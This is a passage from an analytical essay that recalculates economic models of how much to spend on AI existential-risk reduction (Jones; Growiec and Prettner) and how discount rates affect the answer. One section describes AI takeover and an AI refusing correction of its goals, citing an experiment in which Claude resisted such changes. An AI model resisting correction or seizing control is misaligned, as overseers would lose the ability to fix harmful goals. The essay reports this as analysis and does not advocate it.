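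The trouble comes from inconsistent units. In the March 2025 draft, Jones explains in a footnote that one year's GDP counts as 1/T in the model, because a period is T years long. With a ten-year period, an income of 1 is therefore ten years of income, and a share of 0.158 is 1.58 years of income spent on safety. That spending lowers the risk to 0.67 percent in the model. But Jones measures the value of life, 180, in single years of consumption, and in ten-year units it would be 18. As written, the model counts the benefit of ten years of safety spending but only one year of the consumption given up to fund it.

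The same slip is visible in a shortcut that Jones gives for the size of the budget:

s ≈ willingness to pay − 1/(ξT)

He sets the willingness to pay at 60 percent of one year's GDP, or 0.60, and subtracts 0.20 to get 40 percent of GDP. He says this is too large for the shortcut to be accurate, which is why the full solution is lower. But s is a share of ten years' income, and 60 percent of one year's GDP is only 6 percent of ten years' GDP. In the same units, the calculation is 0.06 − 0.20 = −0.14, so the planner should spend nothing.

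In the slides, Jones calls the spending a "one-time investment", which might suggest that people make the sacrifice in a single year. The model's cost would then be right, but 15.8 percent of one year's GDP would buy only a tenth as much safety as the model assumes. To get the published answer this way, spending one year's GDP would have to remove 99.9 percent of the reducible risk, as ten years' GDP does in the baseline, but Jones assumes it removes 50 percent. If the planner spends in one year only and effectiveness stays at 50 percent, the best budget at p = 1 percent is again zero.

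A misreading of the paper is also unlikely to be the problem, because solving the equation with these numbers reproduces every budget in the table above to within rounding.

This correction is a new calculation from Jones's figures and does not appear in his later material or in the two discussions. The January 2025 draft has the same baseline and footnote. His slides from July and August 2025 repeat the calibration and the simulation results. Lashkari reads the baseline budget as 16 percent of $86,000, without asking how many years people would pay it. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), still has the claim about 1 percent of GDP. In January 2026, Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reported the 8 percent average from the simulations and a recommended minimum of more than $310 billion a year.

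### Counting the sacrifice every year

The repair is to count the lost consumption in each of the ten years. This multiplies the cost side of the first-order condition by ten, or equivalently divides the benefit side by ten:

1/(1 − s)² = 0.423 × (1/2)^(10s)

When s is zero, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.423. The first dollar spent on safety raises the chance of survival by an amount worth about 42 cents, and later dollars do less, so the best budget at p = 1 percent is zero.

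The benefit of the first dollar rises in proportion to p, so spending becomes worthwhile once p passes 1/0.423 ≈ 2.4 percent. The budget then grows quickly, reaching 1 percent of GDP at p = 2.6 percent and 2.7 percent at p = 3 percent. At p = 5 percent, the planner spends 8.3 percent of GDP a year and lowers the risk to 3.9 percent. At p = 10 percent, the planner spends 15.8 percent and lowers the risk to 6.7 percent.

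These budgets match earlier ones because, with a ten-year period, the correction divides p by ten. Jones's solutions for risks of 0.5, 1 and 2 percent are therefore the correct solutions for risks of 5, 10 and 20 percent.

The next table repeats his variations with the cost counted every year. At p = 1 percent, the best budget is zero in every row.

| Change from the baseline | Spending begins at p = | Budget at p = 5% (% of GDP a year) | Budget at p = 10% (% of GDP a year) |
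|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 8.3 | 15.8 |
| φ = 0.2 | 5.9% | 0 | 5.9 |
| φ = 0.8 | 1.5% | 13.4 | 20.8 |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.3% | 0 | 7.2 |
| ξ = 0.8 | 1.02% | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Value of life $5 million | 4.7% | 0.6 | 8.3 |
| Value of life $15 million | 1.6% | 12.7 | 20.2 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 1.9% | 16.9 | 28.3 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 3.9% | 1.5 | 5.9 |

Only one of Jones's own cases, the one that counts a future generation, still supports spending at p = 1 percent, and its budget falls from 29.5 percent of GDP to about 5 percent.

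With the correction, the time until the danger arrives matters much more. In the published results, moving the danger from 5 years away to 20 cuts the yearly budget from 16.9 percent to 10.2 percent. After the correction, with p at 5 percent, the budget falls from 16.9 percent to 1.5 percent. People who expect the danger in 20 years have fewer years of life left to protect when it comes, and they have to make sacrifices for longer to protect them. The published version doesn't count those extra years of sacrifice.

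The curvature of the utility function affects the budget much less than it affected the decision to deploy. At p = 5 percent, the corrected budget is 9.4 percent of GDP with log utility, 8.3 percent with θ = 2 and 7.5 percent with θ = 3. The gain from becoming many times richer depends heavily on curvature, but here the planner is only comparing today's consumption with slightly less of it.

### When the best budget is zero

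Jones derives a simple test for when a planner should spend nothing. The first dollar fails to pay for itself if

ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

where the willingness to pay covers the reducible part of the risk, in years of GDP. In his baseline the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, which is comfortably above 1. He notes that the result would flip if φ or ξ were five times smaller, or if p were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

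Counting the cost every year removes T from the test, which becomes ξ × willingness to pay < 1. The baseline now gives 0.3. This product is an approximation. The exact figure is the 0.423 above, because the first dollars remove risk slightly faster than ξ implies. Spending a whole year's GDP on safety would remove a fraction ξ of the reducible risk, and the corrected test compares the value of that reduction with the GDP spent. If removing all of the reducible risk is worth only 0.6 years of GDP, removing half of it can't be worth a full year.

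The threshold depends on ξ. With ξ at 0.5, spending makes sense only if people value removing the reducible risk at more than 1.4 years of GDP. With ξ at 0.8, about 0.62 years is enough, because the first dollars remove risk much faster. At p = 1 percent and φ = 0.5, the value is 0.61 years, well below the first threshold and just below the second. In Jones's formula, the risk removed per dollar changes only gradually between the first dollar and the trillionth. If a few cheap measures would remove much of the risk, a small budget could be worthwhile even where the test implies zero spending.

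The simulation results change as much as the baseline does. When the cost is counted every year and the random values are kept the same, the best budget is zero in about 85 percent of runs, up from 33 percent. It reaches 1 percent of GDP in about 12 percent of runs, down from 65 percent. If p can range up to 10 percent, spending is worthwhile in about half of runs.

### What is left of the 1 percent claim

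The claim that a country should spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year doesn't hold under most of the assumptions Jones considered, but in his model it does hold at the baseline values of φ and ξ if p is above about 2.6 percent. Many people believe p is that high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. He set p at 1 percent to be conservative. The units problem hid how much the budget depends on that choice. Raising p from 1 percent to 5 percent raises the budget from zero to 8 percent of GDP.

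The model also treats GDP and consumption as the same thing, which slightly skews the corrected results. American GDP per person is around $85,000, while consumption per person is $56,000. Measured against GDP, the value of remaining life is about 118 years of GDP per person instead of 180 years of consumption, and spending begins at p = 3.6 percent instead of 2.4 percent.

Economic growth, by contrast, strengthens the case for spending. Jones says that income in the model can be read as growing rapidly because of AI, but his calculations hold it at today's level. If people get richer before the danger arrives, giving up a dollar hurts them less. With θ = 2, a dollar of safety would be worth buying even at p = 1 percent once incomes were about 54 percent higher than today, if a dollar still bought as much safety. Reaching that level would take a little over four years at 10 percent growth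 and more than twenty at 2 percent. The finding that nothing should be spent at p = 1 percent is therefore also fragile, at least for people who expect AI to deliver very fast growth well before it becomes dangerous.

In slides from February 2026 (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*) and May 2026, Jones makes a more modest claim, that it is easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. He presents only the simple calculation based on the value of life, and describes it as incomplete because it ignores how effective the spending would be.

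This claim is easier to test directly. A budget of $100 billion a year is about $290 for each American, or $2,900 over a decade. If a person's remaining life is worth $6.8 million, the spending is justified if it lowers the extinction risk by at least 0.043 percentage points, or about one twenty-third of a 1 percent risk. In the model's baseline, the reduction is only 0.011 points when p is 1 percent, which isn't enough, but it rises to 0.055 points when p is 5 percent, which is. A reader who thinks the first $100 billion a year would reduce the risk several times more than the baseline formula predicts can also accept Jones's claim at p = 1 percent.

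All of these figures also assume that governments should value lives lost to extinction at the usual rate. Chevalier looks at what the United States actually pays to prevent extinction by asteroid. Serious spending began in 2015 with a NASA mission that changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022. She puts the total cost generously at $3 billion, and guesses that this spending halved the risk of an asteroid wiping out the US population. Over ten years, the reduction is about 1.2 in 100,000. Dividing the cost by the expected number of lives saved gives about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for the life remaining after ten years.

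If the planner valued lives at that lower rate, spending on AI safety would begin only when p reached about 24 percent. But asteroid budgets may be too small, so Chevalier's comparison is better evidence of how much governments will spend than of how much they should. In a 2023 survey she cites, 60 percent of Americans thought asteroid defense should be among NASA's top priorities, and she suggests that the public may have trouble judging small probabilities.

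Lashkari questions whether a safety budget can be chosen separately from the pace of AI development. He notes that most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast companies develop it. If safety work slows AI down, it delays growth and medical advances, and the share of GDP spent on research doesn't include that loss. If safety work also makes AI more useful, the gains offset part of the budget. Jones's model leaves out both effects because it assumes income is the same whatever the planner spends.

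## What would a planner give up to be sure that AI is aligned?

In Jones's models, extinction comes at a single moment, either when the planner deploys the AI or at the end of a fixed period. A misaligned AI might instead leave people alive for decades before it became dangerous. Growiec and Prettner (2025) include this possibility in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They also value safety differently, by asking how much consumption a planner would give up every year, forever, to replace a risky AI with one that is certain to be safe.

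Their planner is far more cautious than Jones's. The figures below come from the April 2026 revision unless an earlier version is named. In that revision, the planner rejects the AI if the chance of immediate extinction is above 0.28 percent. Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10 percent for the same curvature of utility. The gap comes from an assumption about how poor a person would have to be for life to be worth nothing.

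### Four probabilities

Growiec and Prettner build up the risk in steps. The chance that transformative AI arrives within a given period is p₁. If it arrives, p₂ is the chance that it takes over, so that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. If it takes over, p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing. And if its goals start out right, p₄ is the chance that it refuses correction when they later turn out to need it. The total extinction probability is

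p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

With all four at one half, the first term is 12.5 percent and the second about 6 percent, for a total of 19 percent.

The last probability concerns whether the AI is "corrigible", AI researchers' term for a system that accepts changes to its goals. Suppose that an aligned AI runs the economy well for thirty years, and people then discover that its factories have been releasing a pollutant that will eventually kill them. They would want the AI to change course. But a system with almost any goal has a reason to resist having that goal changed, because it would then stop pursuing the old one. Researchers observed this kind of resistance in an experiment with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

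Both the best and the worst outcomes require an AI takeover. The paper argues that growth can explode only if machines also make the decisions, because human managers, officials and generals would be too slow. It predicts that competition will push firms and armies to hand over control for the same reason. Once machines do all the work, output can grow as fast as people or machines can build more computers and robots. Computing power has historically grown by 20 to 30 percent a year, so the paper uses 30 percent as an optimistic figure for growth after a takeover. Without a takeover, consumption grows at its historical rate of 1.75 percent a year.

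Two sets of probabilities can give similar total extinction probabilities but very different chances of a takeover that goes well. If all four probabilities are one half, the chance of a good takeover is only 6 percent. If instead AI is certain to arrive and 80 percent likely to take over, and p₃ and p₄ are both 10 percent, that chance is 65 percent. The total extinction probability in this second case is 15 percent, not much lower than in the first.

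The cutoffs below come from comparing a world after takeover with one in which takeover never happens, so the relevant risk is the risk given takeover, p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄. This is 75 percent in the first example and 19 percent in the second. Comparing a headline p(doom) with the cutoffs therefore makes AI look safer than it is, by a large factor if takeover is unlikely.

### Extinction now or later

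In the main case, θ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3 percent. If the only danger is immediate extinction, the planner accepts a risk of up to 0.28 percent (one passage of the paper misprints this as 0.0028 percent). With log utility, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45 percent.

If AI were certain to cause extinction at a known date, that date would have to be at least 196 years away for the planner to deploy it. Under log utility, 42 years would be enough.

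The 196 years and the 0.28 percent are the same result. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a year of life 196 years from now counts for e^(−0.03 × 196), or 0.28 percent, of a year today. Flow utility is almost constant in this version of the model because people are already very close to its ceiling. All the years after the 196th therefore make up 0.28 percent of total discounted welfare, and losing them for certain is as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of losing every year from now on.

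The same reasoning covers an AI that starts out aligned and later refuses correction. The paper assumes that the immediate risk is 0.003 percent and that the later extinction would come after 50 years. Under those assumptions, the planner deploys the AI if the chance of the later extinction is below 1.2 percent. Years after the fiftieth carry 22 percent of the weight, and 22 percent of 1.2 percent is again a little under 0.28 percent.

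The original version of March 2025 contained a different result for delayed extinction, which can't be right. In that version, a planner with θ = 2 would accept a 30 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 30 percent chance of extinction later, as long as the later one was at least 1,785 years away. But the same planner rejects any immediate risk above about one in a hundred thousand, so it would reject the first risk however distant the second was. The revision drops this claim.

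### A danger that grows with the economy

Extinction may also have no fixed date. Growth can have side effects, such as climate change or more powerful weapons, that make each year more dangerous than the last. Growiec and Prettner represent this with an extinction hazard that rises with consumption:

hazard = ε × log C

Here C is consumption relative to a subsistence level and ε is the strength of the link. When consumption grows at a steady 30 percent a year, its logarithm rises by 0.3 each year, so the hazard rises linearly. Extinction is then eventually certain, and faster growth brings it sooner.

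This assumption about the AI's behavior is deliberately pessimistic. When people remain in charge, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work, they put more resources into safety as the danger rises. Here the AI has locked in its values before anyone noticed the problem, and it spends nothing on reducing the hazard.

Under log utility, the planner accepts this AI if ε is below about 0.00087. At that value the hazard starts at 0.9 percent a year and rises by about a quarter of a percentage point every decade. Humanity could expect to survive for only a little over 50 years, but growth of 30 percent would be just enough to compensate the planner for that risk.

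At θ = 1.5, the planner would almost never accept a rising hazard. The paper reports "never", treating a blank in its table, where the computer found no solution, as proof that none exists. But some positive ε must be acceptable, because as ε approaches zero, the AI becomes as good as a perfectly aligned one, which the planner strictly prefers to no AI. A direct calculation gives a cutoff of about 4 in a million for ε, or a hazard that starts at roughly 0.004 percent a year. This is consistent with the paper's own results for a hazard that rises only to a ceiling, where the planner accepts a ceiling of up to 0.009 percent a year.

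### The price of a guarantee

So far the planner could refuse the AI. Growiec and Prettner then assume that nobody can stop its development, and ask what the planner would pay to make sure it was aligned. They measure this as the share of consumption that people could give up in every future year and still be as well off with a safe AI as with the risky one.

Under log utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The derivation is short. Let W be total discounted welfare with an aligned AI. A 10 percent risk of losing it costs 0.1 × W, or p × W in general. Now suppose that people keep only a fraction k of their consumption. Under log utility, this changes flow utility by log k in every year, however rich they are, which adds up to log k/ρ over the whole future. The planner is indifferent when the two losses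 are equal:

−log k/ρ = p × W, and so k = exp(−p × ρ × W)

The share given up is what remains:

willingness to pay = 1 − exp(−p × ρ × W)

(The formula printed in the paper has welfare without AI where the numbers require welfare with aligned AI.)

In the main case, ρ × W is 20.8. This is the sum of the logarithm of today's consumption, which is 10.8 in the paper's units, and the contribution of growth, g/ρ, which is 0.30/0.03 = 10. Multiplying 20.8 by the 10 percent risk gives 2.08, and exp(−2.08) is 0.125, so people would keep one-eighth of their consumption.

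| Risk removed | Share of consumption given up every year |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction, and 10% chance of extinction after 50 years if humanity survives | 93.9% |
| 1% chance of each | 25% |

All of these figures are for log utility, growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent. The authors use only log utility because a planner with θ above 1 would give up almost everything, and they therefore regard the results as a lower bound.

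Log utility has a second role in their argument. They suggest that humanity as a whole may be less risk-averse than a typical person, because a few unusually bold company leaders may make the decision and competition may force them to act. The log case would then reflect some of that pressure. This may well help predict what will happen, but a planner who maximizes the welfare of a representative person has no reason to adopt the risk tolerance of the people running AI companies.

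### Seven years of growth

With growth of 30 percent a year, consumption would recover from an 87.5 percent cut in about seven years, the time it takes to rise eightfold (log 8 divided by 0.30 is 6.9). An American who consumes $56,000 today would start on $7,000, return to $56,000 after seven years, and reach eight times today's level after fourteen. The planner is therefore accepting a permanent seven-year delay in consumption to avoid a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

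The first few years would still be terrible. This hardship counts for little under log utility, because falling from $56,000 to $7,000 reduces utility by exactly as much as failing to rise from $56 million to $448 million. In the model, 30 percent growth also continues forever, which would make people ten trillion times richer than today after a century. Half of ρ × W comes from gains like these. If growth after takeover were only 5 percent, the willingness to pay would be 71 percent, and there would be far less growth to make up for the sacrifice.

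The paper presents the payment as a share of the current economy and calculates that America's part of the 92 percent would be $17.3 trillion a year, or 64 percent of GDP. But in the model, people start paying when the AI takes over, out of an economy growing at 30 percent. The paper says that alignment has to be solved before takeover, so the money would have to come from ordinary incomes in the years before. Its percentages therefore don't translate directly into a budget for today.

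The calculation also assumes that giving up 87.5 percent of consumption would reduce the risk from 10 percent to zero. If the spending removed only half of the risk, the planner would pay at most 65 percent. Like Jones's willingness to pay, the 87.5 percent is an upper limit, not a recommended budget.

This matters for Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that the world's underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". They compare their percentages with an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. The comparison doesn't establish underinvestment, because it leaves out what an additional dollar of spending would achieve.

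Their model can support a more modest claim. Under log utility, giving up 1 percent of consumption for the ten years before takeover would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.02 percentage points, for instance from 10 percent to 9.98 percent. With θ at 1.5 and the value of life that Jones uses, the required reduction would be about 0.04 points. If serious spending could lower a 10 percent risk by even 0.05 points, the authors are right about the direction, but it doesn't follow that the right budget is anywhere near 87.5 percent of consumption.

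### Why this planner accepts so little risk

Growiec and Prettner attribute their planner's caution to bounded utility, but utility is also bounded in Jones's model, where the cutoff at θ = 1.5 is 10.3 percent, nearly forty times higher. AI also produces three times as much growth in Growiec and Prettner's model as in Jones's, which should make their planner more willing to take the risk.

The explanation lies in where each model puts zero. Growiec and Prettner use the formula

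u(c) = (c^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

This is Jones's formula with the constant ū fixed at 1/(θ − 1), so flow utility is zero, the same as death, when consumption c equals 1. Jones instead chooses ū to match the evidence on what people pay to avoid dying, so he can measure consumption in any unit without changing the results. With ū fixed, the results depend on how far above 1 today's consumption is.

The published tables can be reproduced exactly if today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is worth nothing. That ratio would result from measuring consumption in dollars a year and setting that level at $1.

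At θ = 1.5, flow utility is 2 × (1 − 1/√c), with a ceiling of 2. Consumption today is c = 47,000, which has a square root of about 217, so utility is already within 1/217, or 0.46 percent, of the ceiling, and this planner has almost nothing to gain from AI. The discounted average shortfall over the future is 0.36 percent with ordinary growth and 0.08 percent with growth of 30 percent. The difference, 0.28 percent, is the published cutoff.

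A planner who thinks this must also put an extraordinary price on staying alive. The implied value of a year of life, v, shows how high:

| θ | v implied by the published tables | v in Jones's calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 10.8 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 432 | 6 |
| 2 | 47,000 | 6 |

By Jones's arithmetic for a 40-year-old, a v of 432 makes a statistical life worth about $690 million, so people would pay $690 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. The usual evidence suggests they would pay about $10. At θ = 2, a statistical life would be worth $75 billion. No study of wages or safety purchases has produced anything close to these numbers. Under log utility, v is 10.8, only slightly above the plausible range of 3 to 9.

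### The cutoffs with an ordinary value of life

The calculation is easy to repair by keeping Growiec and Prettner's growth rates and discount rate and choosing ū so that v is 6 today. With θ = 1.5, this makes ū equal to 8. Average discounted flow utility is then 8 − 2 × 0.774 = 6.45 without AI and 8 − 2 × 0.167 = 7.67 with it. The factors 0.774 and 0.167 are ρ/(ρ + g/2) at growth rates of 1.75 and 30 percent. The risk cutoff is 1 − 6.45/7.67, or 16 percent.

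The last two columns of the next table are new calculations, which appear in neither paper.

| θ | Published cutoff | Cutoff if life is worth nothing at $1,000 a year | Cutoff if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 45% | 68% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.2% | 8% |

With v at 6, the disagreement with Jones disappears. Jones's planner accepts a 4.9 percent risk at θ = 2. The planner here accepts slightly more, because AI brings faster growth and the discount rate is higher than in Jones's model.

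The published cutoffs are also far too sensitive to curvature. The main case changed from θ = 2 in the 2025 version to θ = 1.5 in the 2026 version, and the cutoff rose more than 200-fold, from 0.001 percent to 0.28 percent. With v held at 6, the same change only doubles the cutoff. Most of the apparent effect of risk aversion in the published tables comes from the value of life rising from hundreds of years of consumption to tens of thousands.

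The other results at θ = 1.5 change as follows:

| Result at θ = 1.5 | Zero at $1 a year | v = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | 0.28% | 16% |
| Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | 196 years | 63 years |
| Highest acceptable chance of extinction after 50 years | 1.2% | 68% |
| Consumption given up to remove a 10% immediate risk | 99.99% | 91% |

The planner in the third row would accept a two-in-three chance that everyone dies in fifty years, largely because a 3 percent discount rate gives little weight to the years after that.

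The last row barely changes. Under log utility, the willingness to pay falls only from 87.5 percent to 80 percent. The value of life matters much less here than in the decision to deploy, because growth arrives either way and makes up for the sacrifice within a few years. Growiec and Prettner's finding that a complete solution to alignment would be worth an enormous sum therefore doesn't depend on where they set zero utility, although their finding that AI should be almost perfectly safe before anyone deploys it does.

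### The case for a low zero

Since death has a utility of zero, flow utility must stay positive, or the planner would prefer some living people to be dead. The authors therefore read c as consumption divided by a subsistence minimum below which a person dies. This also means that the results don't depend on whether they measure consumption in dollars or euros.

The first reason is a good one, because fixing v at 6 treats the lives of very poor people as worse than death. At θ = 1.5, the level at which life is no better than death is about $2,500 a year, and hundreds of millions of people live on less. If that level is set at $1, nobody alive falls below it.

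But the second reason doesn't support $1, because nobody can survive on a dollar a year. If the subsistence minimum were $1,000, today's consumption would be 47 times that, and the cutoff at θ = 1.5 would be 9 percent. A year of life would be worth about 12 years' consumption, which is still high but no longer absurd. So at θ = 1.5, a reasonable subsistence level and a reasonable value of life lead to fairly similar answers. At θ = 2 they don't, because setting utility to zero at $1,000 implies that a year of life is worth 46 years' consumption.

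For a decision about AI, the fit at today's American consumption and above matters more than the fit for the very poor. This is a reason to prefer the cutoffs with v = 6 to the published ones.

### Other reasons for caution or boldness

Even a well-calibrated version of this model could overstate the benefit of a takeover. The authors expect that powerful AI under human control would speed up growth somewhat, but they calculate with consumption growing at only 1.75 percent without a takeover. If it grew at 5 percent, the cutoff at θ = 1.5 and v = 6 would fall from 16 percent to 10 percent.

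They also leave out the possibility that AI helps people live longer, which raised Jones's cutoff at θ = 2 from 4.9 to 29 percent. A companion paper, *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), explains why they treat individual deaths and extinction differently. In it, a person who cares only about themselves faces a yearly chance m of dying alone and a yearly chance M of dying with everyone else. Such a person discounts the future at about m + M and has no reason to distinguish the two risks. A family that replaces its dead with an equal number of births discounts the future at M alone, because children can carry on after any single death but not after extinction.

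Suppose that m is 1 percent and M is 0.1 percent. If medicine halves m, the selfish person's discount rate falls from 1.1 percent to 0.6 percent, and their expected future nearly doubles in value. The family's rate stays at 0.1 percent. The same split appeared in Jones's model, where the gain from longer lives vanished if the population grew no faster as a result.

An AI that lowered other extinction risks would help both the selfish person and the family. Growiec and Prettner accept that this would count in favor of deploying it, but they expect the effect to be small next to the danger from AI itself. They estimate that humanity would last a few hundred thousand years or more if it faced only natural disasters. Including nuclear and biological weapons reduces the estimate to perhaps a tenth to a hundredth of that. They think AI without guaranteed alignment would probably reduce it to decades.

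Those other risks are small, but they are large compared with a cutoff of 0.28 percent. If the expected lifespan without AI is 3,000 years, the extinction hazard is 0.033 percent a year, and at a 3 percent discount rate the planner would accept up to a 1.1 percent chance of immediate extinction to remove it. That is about four times the risk this planner would accept for all the extra consumption under the published calibration. If v is 6, removing the same hazard would raise the cutoff only from about 16 to 17 percent.

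## What difference do the discount rate and future generations make?

At a discount rate of 3 percent, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a two-in-three chance that everyone dies in fifty years in return for growth of 30 percent (with θ at 1.5 and an ordinary value of life). At 0.2 percent, the planner would accept less than a 5 percent chance. Extinction would also prevent future people from being born, which some philosophers regard as nearly the whole loss, and the discount rate affects how much that matters.

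### Discounting welfare and discounting money

Economists use the term "discount rate" for two things. In the AI models, ρ applies to welfare, while governments mostly discount consumption (the goods that money buys). An extra $1,000 may do less good in fifty years than it does today simply because people will be richer and need it less.

The Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, connects the two:

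r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the discount rate on consumption and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. When people get richer by g percent, the welfare from one more dollar falls by about θ × g percent. A dollar next year counts for less than a dollar today because it buys less welfare and because that welfare comes later.

If ρ and growth are both 2 percent and θ is 2, r is 6 percent. If AI raised growth to 10 percent, r would rise to 22 percent, but ρ would still be 2 percent. A planner can therefore see little point in sending money to a rich future and still care a great deal about whether people survive to live in it.

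Confusing the two rates undervalues future lives. Jones's calibration values a year of life at $250,000. Discounting that over fifty years at 3.5 percent, the British rate on consumption, gives about $45,000. But richer people would pay more to stay alive. If the value of a year of life rises by 2 percent a year, the discounted value is about $120,000.

### The official rates

The British Treasury's manual for judging public projects, the Green Book, uses a discount rate of 3.5 percent after inflation. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* calls this the Social Time Preference Rate, but it is a rate on consumption. Freeman and Groom (2026) break it down in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* into 0.5 percent for impatience, 2 percent for growth (θ = 1 times growth of 2 percent) and 1 percent for catastrophic risk. For health, the Treasury leaves out the growth term and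 uses 1.5 percent. The health rate is therefore a rate on welfare and the closest official counterpart to ρ.

If the 1 percent a year for catastrophic risk were all extinction risk, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of surviving the next century. But the Treasury never specified how much of it is extinction risk and how much covers individual deaths or projects becoming obsolete.

In June 2026, a review by Freeman and Groom, commissioned by the Treasury, recommended a standard discount rate of 3 percent. WDEZ reports that the Treasury will cut the rate to 3 percent and publish the details with the budget on October 28. The review also recommended a rate of 1.5 percent for projects that bring the most benefit when society is in trouble, such as pandemic preparedness. AI safety only partly fits this category, because the people it saves might well be rich. For projects big enough to change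 the economy's growth rate, Freeman and Groom would replace the standard rate with a full welfare analysis, the approach attempted in economic models of AI.

In the United States, the White House sets the discount rates for judging regulations in Circular A-4. The 2003 version sets 3 percent for consumption and 7 percent for investment, and neither is a rate on welfare. The Biden administration replaced both with 2 percent in 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, a review of that revision, calls the 2 percent the "social rate of time preference", but it was also a rate on consumption. The government rescinded the revision in January 2025 (Cordes 2026), and EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* quotes the executive order that reinstated the 2003 version.

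The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, is famous for discounting future welfare at only 0.1 percent a year. Its discount rate on consumption, which is the one to compare with the official rates, was about 1.4 percent. Stern saw no ethical reason to care less about people because they live later, and included the 0.1 percent only because humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits.

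| Rate | Used in | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (3% announced) | UK Green Book, most projects | Consumption |
| 1.5% | UK Green Book, health | Welfare |
| 3% | US Circular A-4 (2003) | Consumption |
| 7% | US Circular A-4 (2003) | Return on investment |
| 0.1% | Stern Review | Welfare |

### Births, deaths and other dangers

In Jones's deployment model, births lower the effective rate on welfare and deaths raise it. Other dangers raise it too, because they make later years less likely to happen at all. If they carry an extinction hazard of h percent a year, the effective rate is

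ρ − b + m + h

With ρ at 2 percent, population growth of 1 percent and a hazard of 0.1 percent, the effective rate is 1.1 percent.

Growiec and Prettner multiply the population growth rate by a number between 0 and 1 before subtracting it from ρ, since some planners would subtract only part of it, or none. If the number is 1, the planner maximizes total welfare, so twice as many people at the same standard of living is twice as good. If it is 0, the planner cares only about average welfare, and population growth makes no difference.

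### Patience cuts both ways

Lowering the discount rate always counts against an AI that would cause extinction at a later date. The gains come before the losses, so a lower rate gives the losses more weight relative to the gains. The years after the hundredth carry 5 percent of the total weight at a discount rate of 3 percent, and 82 percent at a rate of 0.2 percent.

When the danger is immediate, the effect of patience depends on the curvature of utility. The next table gives results for 30 percent growth. The first four columns of results come from Growiec and Prettner, and the last is a new calculation with v, the value of a year of life, set at 6.

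| Discount rate ρ | Earliest date for certain extinction, log utility | Earliest date, θ = 1.5 | Highest immediate risk, log utility | Highest immediate risk, θ = 1.5 | The same with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 years | 118 years | 34% | 0.28% | 16% |
| 3% | 42 years | 196 years | 45% | 0.28% | 16% |
| 1% | 85 years | 613 years | 69% | 0.22% | 12% |
| 0.2% | 267 years | 3,567 years | 88% | 0.08% | 4% |

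Under log utility, a more patient planner accepts much more immediate risk. With θ at 1.5, lowering the discount rate hardly changes the acceptable risk until the rate reaches 3 percent, and lowering it further drives the acceptable risk towards zero. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would tolerate a higher immediate risk, which describes only the log-utility pattern. Their results for θ of 1.5 and 2 show the reverse once the discount rate falls below 3 percent.

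To see why, suppose that v is 6 and the AI has a 10 percent risk of killing everyone at once, and consider expected welfare in each year separately. In the first years, deploying the AI lowers expected welfare, because consumption has barely risen and there is a 10 percent chance that nobody is alive. After about three years, if people have survived, they are rich enough to make up for this risk.

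Under log utility, the AI's lead keeps widening from then on, because utility rises by a constant amount each year and that amount is much larger with the AI. A planner who cares more about the far future gives that lead more weight. As the discount rate approaches zero, only the two growth rates matter, and the cutoff approaches 1 − 1.75/30, or 94 percent.

With θ at 1.5, expected welfare is higher with the AI for about 105 years and lower in every year after that. By then, ordinary growth has brought people close to the ceiling on utility, so the extra consumption from AI is no longer worth a 10 percent chance of having no one alive. These later losses matter little to an impatient planner, because the years after the 105th carry only 4 percent of the weight at a discount rate of 3 percent, compared with 81 percent at a rate of 0.2 percent.

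Adding up all the years gives the same answer. At a discount rate of 0.2 percent, the future contains 500 discounted years, and the extra consumption from the AI is worth about 22 of those years at the ceiling. Dividing 22 by 500 gives a cutoff of roughly 4 percent. Even without discounting, the extra consumption would be worth only 27 years, while the future lost to extinction would have no limit.

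Jones had already noticed the bounded case in 2023. With θ = 2, when he lowered the effective discount rate from 2 to 0.55 percent, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent.

### When the sums are infinite

If θ is below 1, total welfare can be infinite even with a positive discount rate. Growiec and Prettner include θ = 0.7, where utility eventually grows at 0.3 times the growth rate of consumption. With consumption growing at 30 percent a year, utility grows at 9 percent, which exceeds a discount rate of 5 percent. Welfare is then infinite with the AI but finite without it, so the planner accepts any immediate risk short of certain extinction.

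At a discount rate of 0.2 percent, ordinary growth also makes the sum infinite. Both options then have infinite value, so the planner can't rank them. Yet this planner would refuse an AI that was certain to cause extinction in a million years, because a million years of welfare is finite.

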